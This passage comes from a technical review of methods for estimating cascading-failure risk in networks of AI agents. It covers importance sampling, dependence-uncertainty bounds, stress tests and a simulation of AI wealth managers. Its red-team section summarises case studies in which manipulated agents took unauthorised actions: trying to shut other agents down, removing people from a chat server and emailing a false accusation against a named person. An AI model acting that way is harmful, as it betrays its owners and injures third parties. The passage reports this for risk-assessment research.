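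Klages-Mundt and Minca suggest that thresholds could be uniformly distributed over any range of uncertainty, but many such ranges violate the assumption about thresholds. Suppose an agent has ten equally important sources and its threshold is uniformly distributed between 45% and 55%. The first four failures have no effect, but the fifth raises the agent's failure probability from 0 to 50%. These are increasing returns, so the guarantee does not apply. AI agents that share a base model may also have similar thresholds, which would violate the assumption that thresholds are independent.

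Choosing 20 of 100 components this way takes 1,810 estimates of expected damage, whereas an exhaustive search would have to evaluate 5.4 × 10²⁰ sets. If each estimate uses 1,000 simulations, the method still needs 1.8 million simulations. Klages-Mundt and Minca used a faster rule of thumb in their experiment on rescuing economic sectors, and they did not test the search for damaging shocks.

Such a search finds damaging scenarios but doesn't give their probability. Klages-Mundt and Minca suggest using these scenarios in stress tests or as a starting point for importance sampling, which could then estimate it.

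### Finding failures and estimating their frequency

Engineers used guided searches on automated systems before language-model agents became common. Adaptive stress testing, developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, searches a simulator for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. It scores each disturbance by the logarithm of its probability, so the scores add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability. The probability of the failing sequence it finds is a lower bound on the total failure probability under the simulator's assumptions. This bound may be far too low, since a million other failing sequences with a probability of 10⁻¹² each would together be 100 times as likely as one with a probability of 10⁻⁸.

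Uesato and colleagues measured how much harder estimation is than search. They trained programs to drive a simulated car and to keep a simulated human body standing, and counted a collision with a wall or a fall as a failure. The fully trained programs rarely failed, so there were few examples to show which starting situations were dangerous. Uesato and colleagues therefore used data from earlier in training, when the programs failed more often, to build a model f(x) that predicts the probability of failure from starting situation x.

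To find a failure, they drew many starting situations and tested the one with the highest f(x). To estimate the overall failure probability, they used importance sampling and drew situations with probability proportional to

p(x) · √f(x),

where p(x) is the situation's ordinary probability. A situation that is 100 times as likely to end in failure is therefore over-sampled only ten times as much, because the search must also cover the less dangerous ones.

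| | Car | Standing body |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one failure, random tests | 1,000 runs | 110,000 runs |
| Finding one failure, guided tests | 5 runs | 33 runs |
| Estimating the probability, random tests | 11,000 runs | 510,000 runs |
| Estimating the probability, guided tests | 750 runs | 15,000 runs |

The first two rows are medians over five trained programs. The last two give the number of runs needed to estimate the true probability to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. For the standing body, guidance made finding a failure about 3,100 times faster but estimating its probability only 34 times faster.

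Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against millions of plain runs, which would not be possible for much rarer failures. Their method also assumes that the final program fails in similar ways to its earlier versions. That assumption is risky. When one of their simpler methods tested a standing program by repeating the situations that had caused failures in training, none of them caused a failure, although the program could still fail in other situations.

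### Red teams and networks of agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which 20 researchers acted as a red team, deliberately trying to make six AI agents fail. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat service, long-term memory and the ability to run commands on their own machines. The paper reports eleven case studies of failures, including one from after the two weeks.

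In one case, an outsider persuaded an agent to follow rules in a document that the outsider could edit. After the outsider changed the rules, the agent tried to make other agents shut down and removed people from the chat server. It also sent the document's link to another agent without being told to. The case study does not report that the second agent acted on the rules, so it shows how a failure could spread but not a completed cascade. In another case, someone posing as the owner had an agent email its contacts a false accusation against a named person.

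Communication between agents also helped contain problems. One agent warned another that a researcher's requests looked like manipulation, and the second agent said it would stop complying with them. An agent also refused repeated attempts to make it broadcast harmful instructions. But agreement between agents was not always independent evidence. Two agents correctly rejected an email claiming that their owner's accounts had been stolen, but both checked by asking the owner through the chat account that had supposedly been stolen. If the claim had been true, both would have made the same mistake.

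Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to show that such failures exist, not estimate how often they occur. They did not document every unsuccessful attempt, and several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The success rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts, since eleven successes could be 55% of 20 attempts or 0.55% of 2,000. Even a complete record would give only the success rate of people trying to break the agents, which may be very different from the failure rate in ordinary use.

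An automated search can record every attempt, but the problem of how those attempts were chosen remains. *T-MAP* (2026) notes that earlier automated red-teaming usually sought one successful attack rather than mapping the range of a model's weaknesses. It uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies its most successful attempts, to look for failures that develop over several actions. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) uses AI agents to look for recurring causes of failure in agents already in commercial use. A more varied search is less likely to miss a whole type of failure. To turn its results into a probability, however, the analyst also needs to know how often each scenario arises in ordinary use, and a search that invents its own scenarios does not measure that.

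*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) uses fault injection to study communication faults between language-model agents, inserting them on purpose because many are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Like the tests in which Xie and colleagues planted errors, these tests cover only what follows a fault, so data on how often faults occur has to come from operating records.

Random Chemistry could in principle be applied to AI agents by disabling or corrupting shared models, data sources and individual agents in a test environment. Rezaei et al. and Clarfeld et al. tested it only on power grids, using a simulator that gives the same result each time for a given set of outages. Language-model agents may respond differently each time. If a set of failures causes a large cascade in 30% of runs, a single test misses it 70% of the time, and the search may discard the set or wrongly conclude that a larger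 one is minimal. Testing each set ten times would reduce the chance of a miss to about 3% but require ten times as many runs. The risk formula would also have to multiply each path's probability by the chance that a large cascade follows.

The search would still cover only the links in the model or test environment, and finding the same paths again cannot reveal a missing link. If a model of OpenAI's agents had included the package repository only as a component that could go offline, Random Chemistry might have found every path in the model many times. Both the jar formula and Chao's method would then have estimated that no paths remained unseen, even though the agents were passing messages through the repository, a link missing from the model.

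## Bounding the tail when dependencies are unknown

An analyst who cannot list the links between agents may still know each agent's marginal probability of failure, but not how the failures are related. Statisticians call this dependence uncertainty. The marginal probabilities alone set an upper limit on the probability of a large event, but that limit is very high.

### The worst case that the failure rates allow

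Each of the hundred agents fails on 1% of days, so the average number of failures per day, E[L], is 1 under any pattern of dependency. A day with at least 10 failures contributes at least 10 to that average, and any other day contributes at least 0. Therefore

E[L] ≥ 10 · P(L ≥ 10), which gives P(L ≥ 10) ≤ 1/10.

This bound is Markov's inequality. The failure rates alone can't give a tighter one, because some patterns of dependency reach it. In one such pattern, the agents are in ten teams of ten. On 10% of days, one team chosen at random fails completely, and on all other days nothing fails. Each agent then fails on 10% · 1/10 = 1% of days, and a large event happens on 10% of days.

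The lowest possible probability is zero, which results if exactly one randomly chosen agent fails each day. The same failure rates are therefore consistent with any probability from 0 to 10%.

| Dependence among the agents | At least 10 failures | At least 50 failures | All 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 day in 13 million | practically never | practically never |
| Hidden component | 1 day in 10,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | practically never |
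| Worst case | 1 day in 10 | 1 day in 50 | 1 day in 100 |

Each entry in the last row needs a different pattern of dependency, so the three cannot all be true of one network.

Records can rule out part of this range. If large events happened on 10% of days, the chance of a year without one would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. By the rule of three, a year without a large event lowers the upper limit to 0.8% per day, which is still about 100,000 times the figure for independent agents.

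Value at risk can rise just as sharply. At the 1% level, it is 4 agents under independence and 99 in the worst case. To reach 99, a random 99 of the hundred agents must fail together on one day in 99, which is slightly more than 1% of days, and none can fail on any other day. The tail value at risk rises from 4.4 to 100 if all the agents fail on the same 1% of days.

In general, the worst-case value at risk of a total is at least the sum of the individual values at risk, and it may approach the sum of the individual tail values at risk (De Vecchi, Nendel and Vanduffel, 2026, *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk*). At the 1% level, each agent has a value at risk of 0 and a tail value at risk of 1, so the sums for the network are 0 and 100.

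When losses vary in size, a simple bound comes from giving each system a share u_i of the total loss s. If the total reaches s, at least one system must have reached its share, so

P(X₁ + … + X_d ≥ s) ≤ the smallest value of Σ P(X_i ≥ u_i) over all shares that add up to s.

*Model-free bounds on Value-at-Risk using extreme value information and statistical distances* (Lux and Papapantoleon, 2016) notes that this bound is exact for two losses but may be too loose for more. For the hundred agents it gives only 91%, because a day with 10 failures must include at least one of any 91 agents. Researchers therefore often use a numerical method called the rearrangement algorithm, which lists each system's bad outcomes in a column and reorders the entries within each column until the row totals are as equal as possible. Lux and Papapantoleon add that even exact bounds are typically too wide for practical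 use if they rest on the marginal probabilities alone.

### Hidden dependence

Fitting a model of the dependence to data and allowing only small departures from it does not help narrow the range for sufficiently rare events. De Vecchi and colleagues prove that, however small the permitted departure, beyond some level of rarity the worst case is the same as if the analyst knew nothing about the dependence.

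Their proof uses a copula, a function that describes how several quantities depend on one another, separately from how each behaves alone. Let c be the copula of the fitted model. Losses X₁ to X_n have hidden dependence if there is a rare event A with two properties:

- All the losses take their highest values when A happens.
- When A does not happen, the losses depend on one another as the fitted model describes: P(X₁ ≤ a₁, …, X_n ≤ a_n | not A) = c(P(X₁ ≤ a₁ | not A), …, P(X_n ≤ a_n | not A)).

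The definition does not specify how the losses are related during A. For example, suppose all hundred agents fail together on 1 day in 1,000, and on other days each fails independently with a probability of 0.9%. Each agent then fails on 1% of days. The correlation between any two agents' failures is only 0.1, and 69% of one-year records contain no day of total failure.

The argument has four steps:

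1. Take any joint distribution with the given marginal probabilities, including the worst one, and let A be the event that the total loss is among its highest. For example, A might cover the worst 0.1% of outcomes.
2. Rearrange each loss separately so that its highest values fall within A. This doesn't change how often any value occurs, and no loss becomes smaller during A, so the total does not become smaller there either.
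3. Outside A, replace the dependence with that of the fitted model. A measure that looks only at the worst 0.1% of outcomes does not register this change.
4. Make A rarer. The new distribution then gets closer to the fitted one, because the two differ substantially only during A. Once A is rare enough, the new distribution lies within the permitted distance.

Once the analyst fixes a limit on the distance, the theorem gives a level of rarity beyond which that limit does not lower the worst case. If the analyst instead fixes the level first, for example at the worst 1% of days, a strict enough limit does lower the worst case.

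De Vecchi and colleagues calculate the effect for a portfolio of 500 equal loans, each with a 1% chance of default within a year. In the fitted model, a borrower defaults if its net liability gets too high. Net liabilities are normally distributed, and those of any two borrowers have a correlation of 0.1. This gives a value at risk of 41 defaults at the 0.1% level.

To decide how far the truth might lie from this normal model, they measured the distance between the model and a Student's t model, which makes joint extremes more common. The two models differ more when the t model has fewer degrees of freedom. With 20 degrees of freedom, they say, the two may be hard to tell apart in data. They then treated as possible every model no further from the normal model than the t model is, including one in which all 500 borrowers sometimes default together.

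| Degrees of freedom | Distance | Probability that all default together | Tail value at risk (1% level), compared with the fitted model | Value at risk (0.1% level), compared with the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.106 | 0.56% | 8.8 times | 12.2 times |
| 5 | 0.092 | 0.42% | 7.4 times | 12.2 times |
| 10 | 0.073 | 0.27% | 5.3 times | 12.2 times |
| 20 | 0.055 | 0.15% | 3.6 times | 12.2 times |

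The value at risk is 500 in every row because total default is more likely than 0.1%. In this example, the square of the distance is the average share of loans whose outcome must change to turn one model into the other. At a distance of 0.055, that share is 0.3%, or 1.5 loans out of 500. Total default in 0.15% of years adds defaults for about 0.15% of loans on average, and removing as many defaults in other years keeps each loan's default rate at 1%. Below a distance of about 0.045, their formula no longer guarantees that the value at risk can reach 500.

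For 50,000 loans and a t model with 20 degrees of freedom, the worst case was between 7.8 and 27 times the fitted value. The ratio was highest when the fitted correlation and default rate were lowest, since the fitted model then predicts the smallest losses.

De Vecchi and colleagues anticipate the objection that such extreme dependence is unrealistic and results from the analyst specifying too little. They reply that an analyst without enough data on the tail should allow for a broad range of tail behaviour, and they cite evidence that extreme losses sometimes occur together. This justifies considering joint extremes, but evidence that many loans fail together does not show that all 500 might default in one year. Their choice of distance is also questionable, because it measures how much of the distribution changes and not whether any mechanism could cause the change. A t model and a model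 with occasional total default can therefore be equally far from the fitted model without being equally plausible.

A mechanism is easier to name for AI agents: a model that they all call could have an outage. The component hidden among the hundred agents is a hidden dependence shared by the 50 agents that need it.

An earlier paper, *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation Under Dependence Uncertainty* (De Vecchi, Nendel and Streicher, 2024), proves a similar result for losses that look independent. In its example, 1,000 borrowers each default with probability 1%, and their defaults have a correlation below 0.1. The worst-case value at risk at the 0.1% level is 50 times the figure that applies if the once-in-a-thousand-years event has not happened.

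### What partial knowledge is worth

Information about joint failures lowers the limit much more than information about single ones. Suppose the analyst knows that every pair among the hundred agents fails together on 0.01% of days, exactly as often as independent agents would. The 4,950 pairs then produce an average of 0.495 joint failures a day. Since 10 failed agents contain 45 pairs, Markov's inequality gives

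P(L ≥ 10) ≤ 0.495/45 = 1.1%.

This limit can also be reached. Suppose that on 1.1% of days 10 randomly chosen agents fail, on 89% of days one randomly chosen agent fails, and on the rest none fail. Each agent then fails on 1% of days and the correlation between any two is exactly zero, yet a large event happens about every three months, compared with once in 36,000 years if the agents failed independently.

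The same reasoning works for groups of any size k up to 10. If every group of k agents fails together as often as it would under independence, then

P(L ≥ 10) ≤ C(100, k) · 0.01^k / C(10, k).

| Size of group with known joint failure rate | Upper limit on the probability of a large event |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 0.000017% |

The last figure is only about twice the true probability for independent agents. But an analyst can hardly measure such rates, because any given three independent agents fail together only once in about 2,700 years. Pooling all the pairs or triples gives more data, but a few extreme days can then dominate the average. With the hidden component, the true average is 0.62 failing pairs a day, but an analyst whose record contains no failure of the component would estimate 0.49.

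Operators can more easily measure how often at least one agent in a group fails. Lux and Papapantoleon derive bounds from such information, using the distribution of the largest or smallest loss within a group. If the hundred agents have no failures on 37% of days, as they would under independence, then at least one fails on the other 63%. Subtracting one failure from each of those days lowers the overall average from 1 failure a day to 0.37. A large event, with at least 10 failures, still has at least 9 after the subtraction, so its probability is at most 0.37/9 = 4.1%.

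In Lux and Papapantoleon's numerical examples, additional information typically tightened the bounds significantly. With information on group maxima, the bounds became tighter further into the tail, whereas knowing that the true dependence is close to a fitted model eventually stops helping. An analyst who can choose what to measure should therefore look at joint extremes rather than how well a model fits ordinary days.

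### Sampling networks that fit known totals

Sometimes the analyst knows how much each system sends and receives in total but not which systems are connected. Bank regulators often face this problem because they can see a bank's total lending to other banks but not the individual loans. In *A Bayesian methodology for systemic risk assessment in financial networks*, Veraart (2015) presented joint work with Axel Gandy on how losses spread through such a network.

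For example, suppose each of three banks owes the other two a total of 10 and is owed a total of 10. If bank 1 owes bank 2 an amount x, the totals determine all the other debts:

| | Owed to bank 1 | Owed to bank 2 | Owed to bank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 owes | – | x | 10 − x |
| Bank 2 owes | 10 − x | – | x |
| Bank 3 owes | x | 10 − x | – |

Any x from 0 to 10 fits. Suppose each bank can absorb a loss of 7 and creditors recover nothing from a failed bank. If bank 1 fails and x = 5, the other two lose 5 each and survive. If x = 9, bank 2 loses 9 and fails. Bank 3 then loses 1 from bank 1 and 9 from bank 2, so it fails too. All three banks fail if x is below 3 or above 7, and otherwise only bank 1 fails.

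Maximum entropy, a common method, fills in the missing debts by spreading them as evenly as the totals allow. Here it gives x = 5 and predicts no contagion. Andrecut (2016), in *Systemic Risk, Maximum Entropy and Interbank Contagion*, argues that this method severely underestimates contagion because it links every bank to every other, while real banks lend to relatively few. He proposes an algorithm that reconstructs networks with few links and reports that it gives more reliable risk estimates in numerical tests.

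Gandy and Veraart sample many possible networks instead of choosing one. In their journal article, they start with a prior distribution, which describes how likely each pattern of debts is before the analyst sees the totals. They then condition it on the totals and on any individual debts that the regulator can see. A Gibbs sampler draws example networks from the resulting distribution by repeatedly redrawing part of the network given the rest. The analyst runs the shock on each example and counts how often a large cascade follows.

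In the three-bank example, if every x is equally likely, all three banks fail in 60% of the sampled networks. If the prior allows each bank only one creditor, x must be 0 or 10, and all three fail in every sampled network. The totals are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the prior. Learning the size of a single debt would determine x, and therefore whether all three banks fail.

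An analyst could apply the method to AI agents whose operator has logs or bills showing each agent's total traffic but no record of who contacted whom. However, the method spreads these totals only over links the analyst considers possible. Message totals from the approved channels would not have included the messages OpenAI's agents exchanged through a package repository.

### Cascade size from local data

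In a very large network with randomly placed links, it may be possible to calculate the size of a cascade without knowing who is connected to whom. *Resilience to contagion in financial networks* (Amini, Cont and Minca, 2011) does this using three numbers for each bank: how many banks it has lent to, how many have lent to it, and how many of its borrowers can default before it fails.

In terms of agents, let μ(j, k) be the share of agents that read j others and have k readers, and let λ be the average number of readers. Among these agents, let p(j, k, θ) be the share that fail once θ of their sources have failed, with θ = 0 for those that fail at the start. If each source has failed with probability π, the probability at the next step is

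I(π) = Σ μ(j, k) · (k/λ) · Σ p(j, k, θ) · P(at least θ of j sources have failed),

where the first sum covers all j and k and the second all θ. The factor k/λ gives more weight to agents with many readers, since a randomly chosen link is more likely to lead to them. The cascade stops at the smallest π for which I(π) = π.

Suppose every agent reads three others and has three readers. A share ε has failed at the start, 20% fail as soon as one source fails, and the rest fail once two do. The equation becomes

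π = ε + 0.2 · [1 − (1 − π)³] + (0.8 − ε) · (3π² − 2π³).

In this example π is also the final share of failed agents:

| Failed at the start | Failed at the end |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 2% | 7.0% |
| 2.5% | 11% |
| 3% | 100% |

Amini and colleagues also give a test for resilience to very small shocks, which a network passes if its branching mean is below 1. Here each failed agent has three readers, and each reader has a 20% probability of failing from a single failed source, so the branching mean is 0.6 and the network passes. It can still collapse under larger shocks. In the table, 3% of agents failing at the start is enough to bring down the rest.

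They checked their results on a simulated network of 10,000 banks, with links and loans modelled on Brazilian data. With 0.1% of banks failing at the start, the formula for small shocks closely matched the simulation. The amplification rose sharply once the banks' capital fell below a critical ratio. The most dangerous banks had many creditors and many loans large enough for one default to ruin the lender.

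The theorem covers networks drawn at random from all those with the given local data. As the networks grow, the share of agents that fail approaches the calculated value in almost all of them, but the theorem does not give the probability of an exceptional network in which far more agents fail. It also excludes clusters and hidden shared components, because the links are random apart from matching the local data.

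### Updating after a partial observation

*Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems* (Liu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for updating the estimated risk to the remaining agents when a few begin to fail. The formula applies to a team of agents, such as robots, that try to agree on a meeting time. Each agent moves its proposed time towards those of its neighbours, using slightly outdated messages and with random noise. An agent fails if its proposal ends up too far from the group average.

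In this model, the agents' deviations from the average follow a joint normal distribution that depends on the communication network, the delay and the noise. Suppose agent j's deviation currently has mean μ_j and variance σ_j², and write σ_jk for its covariance with agent k's. If the operator then observes agent k at y_k, the new values for agent j are

mean = μ_j + (σ_jk/σ_k²) · (y_k − μ_k) and variance = σ_j² − σ_jk²/σ_k².

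For example, let both agents have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.6, and count a deviation beyond 3 in either direction as a failure. Before any observation, agent j fails with probability 0.27%. If agent k is at 3, agent j's mean rises to 1.8 and its variance falls to 0.64, so its failure probability rises to 6.7%. If agent k is at 0, the failure probability falls to 0.018%.

The calculation is quick because each new observation only adjusts the previous result. Liu, Pandey and colleagues use it to compute the tail value at risk of each agent's deviation. In their examples with 20 agents, the risk stayed close to the failed agent when the agents formed a line, and was the same for all the other agents when every agent communicated with every other.

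The formula holds only if the agents respond linearly to one another, the noise is normal and independent, all messages have the same delay, and the communication network is fixed and known. A language model that either accepts or rejects a false claim does not respond linearly. The method also updates only the agents' states, not the network. If ten apparently unrelated agents failed together, an engineer would suspect a missing link, but the formula would keep the same covariances.

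### Averaging over several models

Averaging over possible models, as in the earlier example of an unlisted link, requires a credence for each one, meaning the probability that it is correct. Suppose the analyst has 90% credence in a branching mean of 0.5 and 10% credence in 0.9. By the branching formula, the probability that a trigger leads to at least 100 failures is

0.9 · 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ + 0.1 · 1.7% ≈ 0.17%.

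The pessimistic model accounts for all but about one part in 100 million of this figure. Averaging the branching means instead of the probabilities would give a mean of 0.54 and a probability of about 8 in 10 billion, which is about two million times too low.

The average applies to a single trigger, and treating it as a constant rate gives wrong results over longer periods. With one trigger a day, a constant rate of 0.17% would give a 46% chance of at least one large cascade in a year. But whichever value is correct, 0.9 or 0.5, applies every day. If it is 0.9, a large cascade within the year is almost certain, and if it is 0.5, there will almost certainly be none. The averaged probability is therefore about 10%, roughly the probability that 0.9 is correct.

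New evidence should change the credences. By Bayes' rule, the analyst multiplies each credence by the probability that the model gave to the observations, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Small cascades are especially informative because they are common enough to count. A trigger leads to at least 10 failures with probability 19% if the branching mean is 0.9 and 1.4% if it is 0.5. After 30 triggers without such a cascade, the credence in 0.9 is

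0.1 · 0.81³⁰ / (0.1 · 0.81³⁰ + 0.9 · 0.986³⁰) ≈ 0.03%.

The averaged probability of at least 100 failures falls with it, to about 5 in a million.

Small cascades are evidence about large ones only because each model predicts both together. A hidden component that fails on 1 day in 10,000 causes no small cascades that would reveal it. If the analyst begins with 10% credence that such a component exists, a year without a failure lowers that only to 9.7%. A period without failures lowers credence in a pessimistic model much only if the model predicted that a failure would probably have happened by now.

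### Who sets the credence, and when to give a range

When the credence cannot be estimated from data, the person who chooses it largely determines the answer. In the branching example, a credence of 1% in the pessimistic model gives a probability of 0.017%, and a credence of 30% gives 0.5%. De Vecchi, Nendel and Vanduffel cite the Actuarial Association of Europe's warning that many models may fit the available data, so the final choice is partly subjective. An operator who wants to launch a system has reason to choose a low credence, and an outside reviewer might choose a higher one from the same evidence.

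One remedy is to calculate the credence at which the decision changes. Suppose a large cascade costs $10 million, there is one trigger a day, and a safeguard that prevents large cascades costs $5,000 a day. The expected loss without the safeguard is about $170,000 a day if the branching mean is 0.9 and negligible if it is 0.5. The safeguard is worth its cost if the credence in a branching mean of 0.9 is above about 3%. Two reviewers with credences of 5% and 20% disagree about the risk by a factor of four, but both should adopt the safeguard.

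An average is useful when the credences are based on evidence, such as how often similar models have failed in the past, and when someone needs a single figure, for example to set an insurance premium. A range is better when the credences are little more than guesses, because an average of 0.17% doesn't show that one model gives 1.7% and the other almost zero. According to De Vecchi, Nendel and Vanduffel, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, encourages banks to identify their key assumptions and estimate bounds on the uncertainty.

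The analyst also has to judge which models to admit. If the analyst admits every dependence that fits the failure rates, the range for the hundred agents runs from 0 to 10% per day, and almost any precaution could seem justified. If the analyst admits only the two branching models, the range leaves out the hidden component. A range is therefore most informative when the analyst reports each end with the dependence that produces it, so that an engineer can check whether the system could behave that way. For example, the 10% figure requires whole teams of ten agents to fail together every ten days on average, which an operator would notice within weeks.

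## Stress tests under uncertain dependencies

In a stress test, the tester assumes a shock and follows it through a model or a real system to measure the damage. The test covers only the dependency patterns that the tester specifies, whereas mathematical bounds cover every pattern that fits the failure rates, including many that no real network would show. But for each pattern it covers, the test shows which systems fail and how much loss results.

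### One shock, several possible networks

The tester chooses a shock, states which dependencies to assume, and follows the losses until nothing more fails. The tester then repeats the calculation with other plausible dependencies and reports the range of losses.

Suppose a company has a hundred agents. Provider P supplies the language model for 30 of them, provider Q for 40 and provider R for 30. Each agent that stops working for a day costs the company $10,000. The shock is that P goes offline for a day.

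| Assumed dependencies | Agents that fail | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| P's agents switch to Q, which has room for them | 0 | $0 |
| No agent can switch, and there are no hidden links | 30 | $300,000 |
| No agent can switch, and 10 of R's agents use a search tool that runs on P | 40 | $400,000 |
| P's agents switch to Q and overload it | 70 | $700,000 |
| The same overload, and 10 of R's agents use the search tool | 80 | $800,000 |

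With the backup arrangement, the loss is zero if Q has spare capacity and $800,000 if it does not, which is more than double the loss without a backup. An engineer can resolve much of this uncertainty by checking the company's usage limit with Q, so the report should state the assumption behind each figure as well as the range.

### From a conditional loss to a probability

The $800,000 is a loss given that P goes offline, Q overloads and the search tool runs on P. To obtain a tail probability, the analyst has to add up over all the separate combinations of shock s and network n:

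P(L ≥ K) = Σ P(s) · P(n | s) · P(L ≥ K | s and n).

A stress test supplies only the last factor. Estimating the first factor requires data or a judgement about how often each shock happens. If the list of shocks is incomplete, it gives only a lower bound on the total.

The middle factor can change with the shock. Suppose P goes offline on 1 day in 500, and Q lacks room for P's agents on 5% of all days. If these are independent, Q is overloaded on 1 day in 10,000. But heavy demand may cause both, and if Q lacks room on half of the days when P goes offline, the overload happens on 1 day in 1,000.

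Insurers face the same problem when they cover many companies against AI failures, since one faulty model could lead to hundreds of claims. Suppose an insurer has sold 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the value at risk at the 1-in-200 level, which European Union rules use to set insurers' capital, is $19 million. The insurer then adds a scenario in which a faulty model update makes 200 customers claim in the same year. The value at risk stays at $19 million if the insurer treats this as a 1-in-1,000-year event, but rises to about $208 million if it treats it as a 1-in-100-year event.

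Insurers can base such a judgement about storms on many decades of records. Large language models are too new to have a comparable record, so an estimate of the probability of the faulty update would rest mostly on expert opinion.

### Reverse tests and fault injection

The calculation for provider P is a forward test, which goes from a shock to a loss. A reverse test starts from a loss that the operator could not accept and works back to its possible causes. Suppose the company could not survive losing 60 of its agents for a day. An outage at P alone would cause that loss only if Q overloaded. Outages at any two providers would always cause it, and so would the failure of anything else that 60 agents share, such as a login service or a payment account. Engineers can then look for such a shared component even if the system diagram doesn't show one.

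Automated searches for failure paths are a kind of reverse stress test, but they cover only the links in the model. People who run a reverse stress test by discussion can also propose links that the model lacks.

In fault injection, the operator deliberately causes a limited fault in a running system and records what happens. If the operator blocks access to P for ten minutes and 40 agents stop instead of the expected 30, the extra ten have a dependency that nobody had listed. The operator doesn't have to think of hidden dependencies in advance, because they are already present in the real system.

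A fault introduced in a live system has to stay small enough to be safe, so the test can miss failures that only a larger fault would cause. Suppose Q can serve 60 agents and already serves 40. If the operator cuts off only three of P's agents, Q can take them over, but a full outage of P would send Q 30 agents and overload it. An operator could instead run the full outage in a copy of the system, though the copy may lack some of the real system's links to the outside world.

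### AI wealth managers in a falling market

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) gives a detailed example of a forward test. Kohli simulated AI agents that manage people's savings to find out when they would deepen a stock-market fall and what would prevent it. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, dated October 30, 2026.

The simulated market contains 20 large American companies. Its price movements come from 8,312 days of real returns between 1990 and 2022, which the simulation cuts into blocks of about 20 days and reshuffles. The agents' trades then move prices further. In the baseline, agents manage 5% of the market, a figure Kohli treats as a scenario, not an estimate.

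Each day, an agent forms a view of each company, adjusts the client's target holdings, checks the risk and trades. Half of the agents reduce their shareholdings when volatility, the size of recent price swings, rises above a target. When volatility is twice the target, they hold half as many shares. Separately, 30% of agents halve their holdings when a client's portfolio falls more than 15% below its previous peak. Clients also consult their agents more often after large market moves.

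An agent's view has a part that all providers' models share, a part specific to its provider and a part specific to the client. The average correlation between two agents' views is

ρ = (1 − h) · [c + (1 − c) · H],

where h is the client-specific share of the variation, c is the correlation between different providers' models, and H is the sum of the squared market shares. The leading chatbot had 80.5% of worldwide use in September 2026, which gives H = 0.66. Kohli takes c = 0.48 from an earlier study of trading by language models and sets h = 0.4, so ρ is about 0.49. The effective number of independent decision-makers among N agents is

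N / [1 + (N − 1) · ρ],

which approaches 1/ρ, or about 2.0, as N grows. The average view of a million agents therefore varies as much as the average view of two independent investors. Splitting the market among many small providers would raise the number only to 3.5, because their models would still share part of every view.

Kohli measures the damage by a value at risk. The agents' own trading makes the market index fall by more than this value in only 1% of five-day periods. The value at risk was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Ordinary statistics hardly changed. For example, the index's annual volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market.

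This value at risk did not rise when fewer providers served the agents. An agent with a strong view typically sells one company's shares to buy another's, so similar views cause crowding in particular shares but little selling of the whole market. The automatic risk rules make many agents sell part of every shareholding at the same time. Kohli compared the agents with a traditional automated adviser that has the same views but reviews each client only once a month. The constantly active agents produced a value at risk 1.5 to 1.9 times as high. This comparison is imprecise because each setting had only three simulated economies. At a 5% market share, the ratio was 1.82, give or take 0.79.

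The tests of possible remedies were more precise, because each remedy faced exactly the same price history, clients and views as the baseline:

| Measure | Change in value at risk |
|---|---|
| Ten equally large providers | 0% ± 5 |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% ± 4 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% ± 6 |
| A cap on agents' trading after heavy volume | −35% ± 4 |
| Different risk settings for different agents | −52% ± 6 |
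| The last three measures together | −63% ± 4 |

If the three effective measures worked independently, together they would cut the value at risk by 76%. But they overlap because agents with varied settings and slower trades seldom trade enough to reach the cap. The cap applied on 15% of days when used alone and on 0.7% of days when the measures were combined.

The best measure also depends on the rule that causes the selling. When every agent used a volatility target, varying the settings cut the value at risk by 65% and slower trading cut it by 19%. When every agent sold after a 15% loss, slower trading cut it by 34%, while varying the settings had no clear effect.

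Kohli also replayed seven real market crises with the agents added. The agents had the largest effect in the 2020 crash. The index of the 20 companies fell by 39.7% in reality, and agents with a 10% market share deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. With the combined measures, the extra fall was 2.5 ± 2.6 points. In the 2008 replay, the agents made the final low slightly less deep because they sold early and bought back before the market reached its bottom.

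Like any stress test, the replay gives a result that is conditional on its scenario. If we count one crash of that speed and size in the 33 years of data, the best estimate of its frequency is 3% a year, with a 95% interval from about 0.08% to 17%. The probability of the deeper crash also depends on how likely agents are to reach a 10% market share.

### Which results depend on the assumptions

The figure of 2.0 decision-makers depends heavily on h, the client-specific share of each view, for which Kohli gives no empirical source. Elsewhere the paper varies h from 0.2 to 0.9, and over that range the same formula gives between 1.5 and 12 independent decision-makers. The provider shares are also only a rough substitute for shares of investment advice, since they describe general chatbot use.

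The weak effect of provider concentration depends partly on the rule for price movements. Kohli assumes that the price change grows with the square root of the agents' accumulated net buying or selling. Suppose earlier trades have left one company with 4 units of net buying and another with 4 units of net selling. In arbitrary units, the first price is up 2 and the second is down 2, so the average is unchanged. If agents then sell one unit of each, the first price is up √3 = 1.73 and the second is down √5 = 2.24, so the average falls by only 0.25. Without the earlier trades, the same sales would lower the average by 1. Under this rule, when many agents share the same views about which companies to buy and sell, their earlier trades can therefore reduce the average price fall in a general sale.

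If price changes are proportional to the amount traded, the average falls by 1 in both cases. Kohli also ran this version, and the apparent benefit of concentration became statistically indistinguishable from zero. Concentration still did not increase the value at risk.

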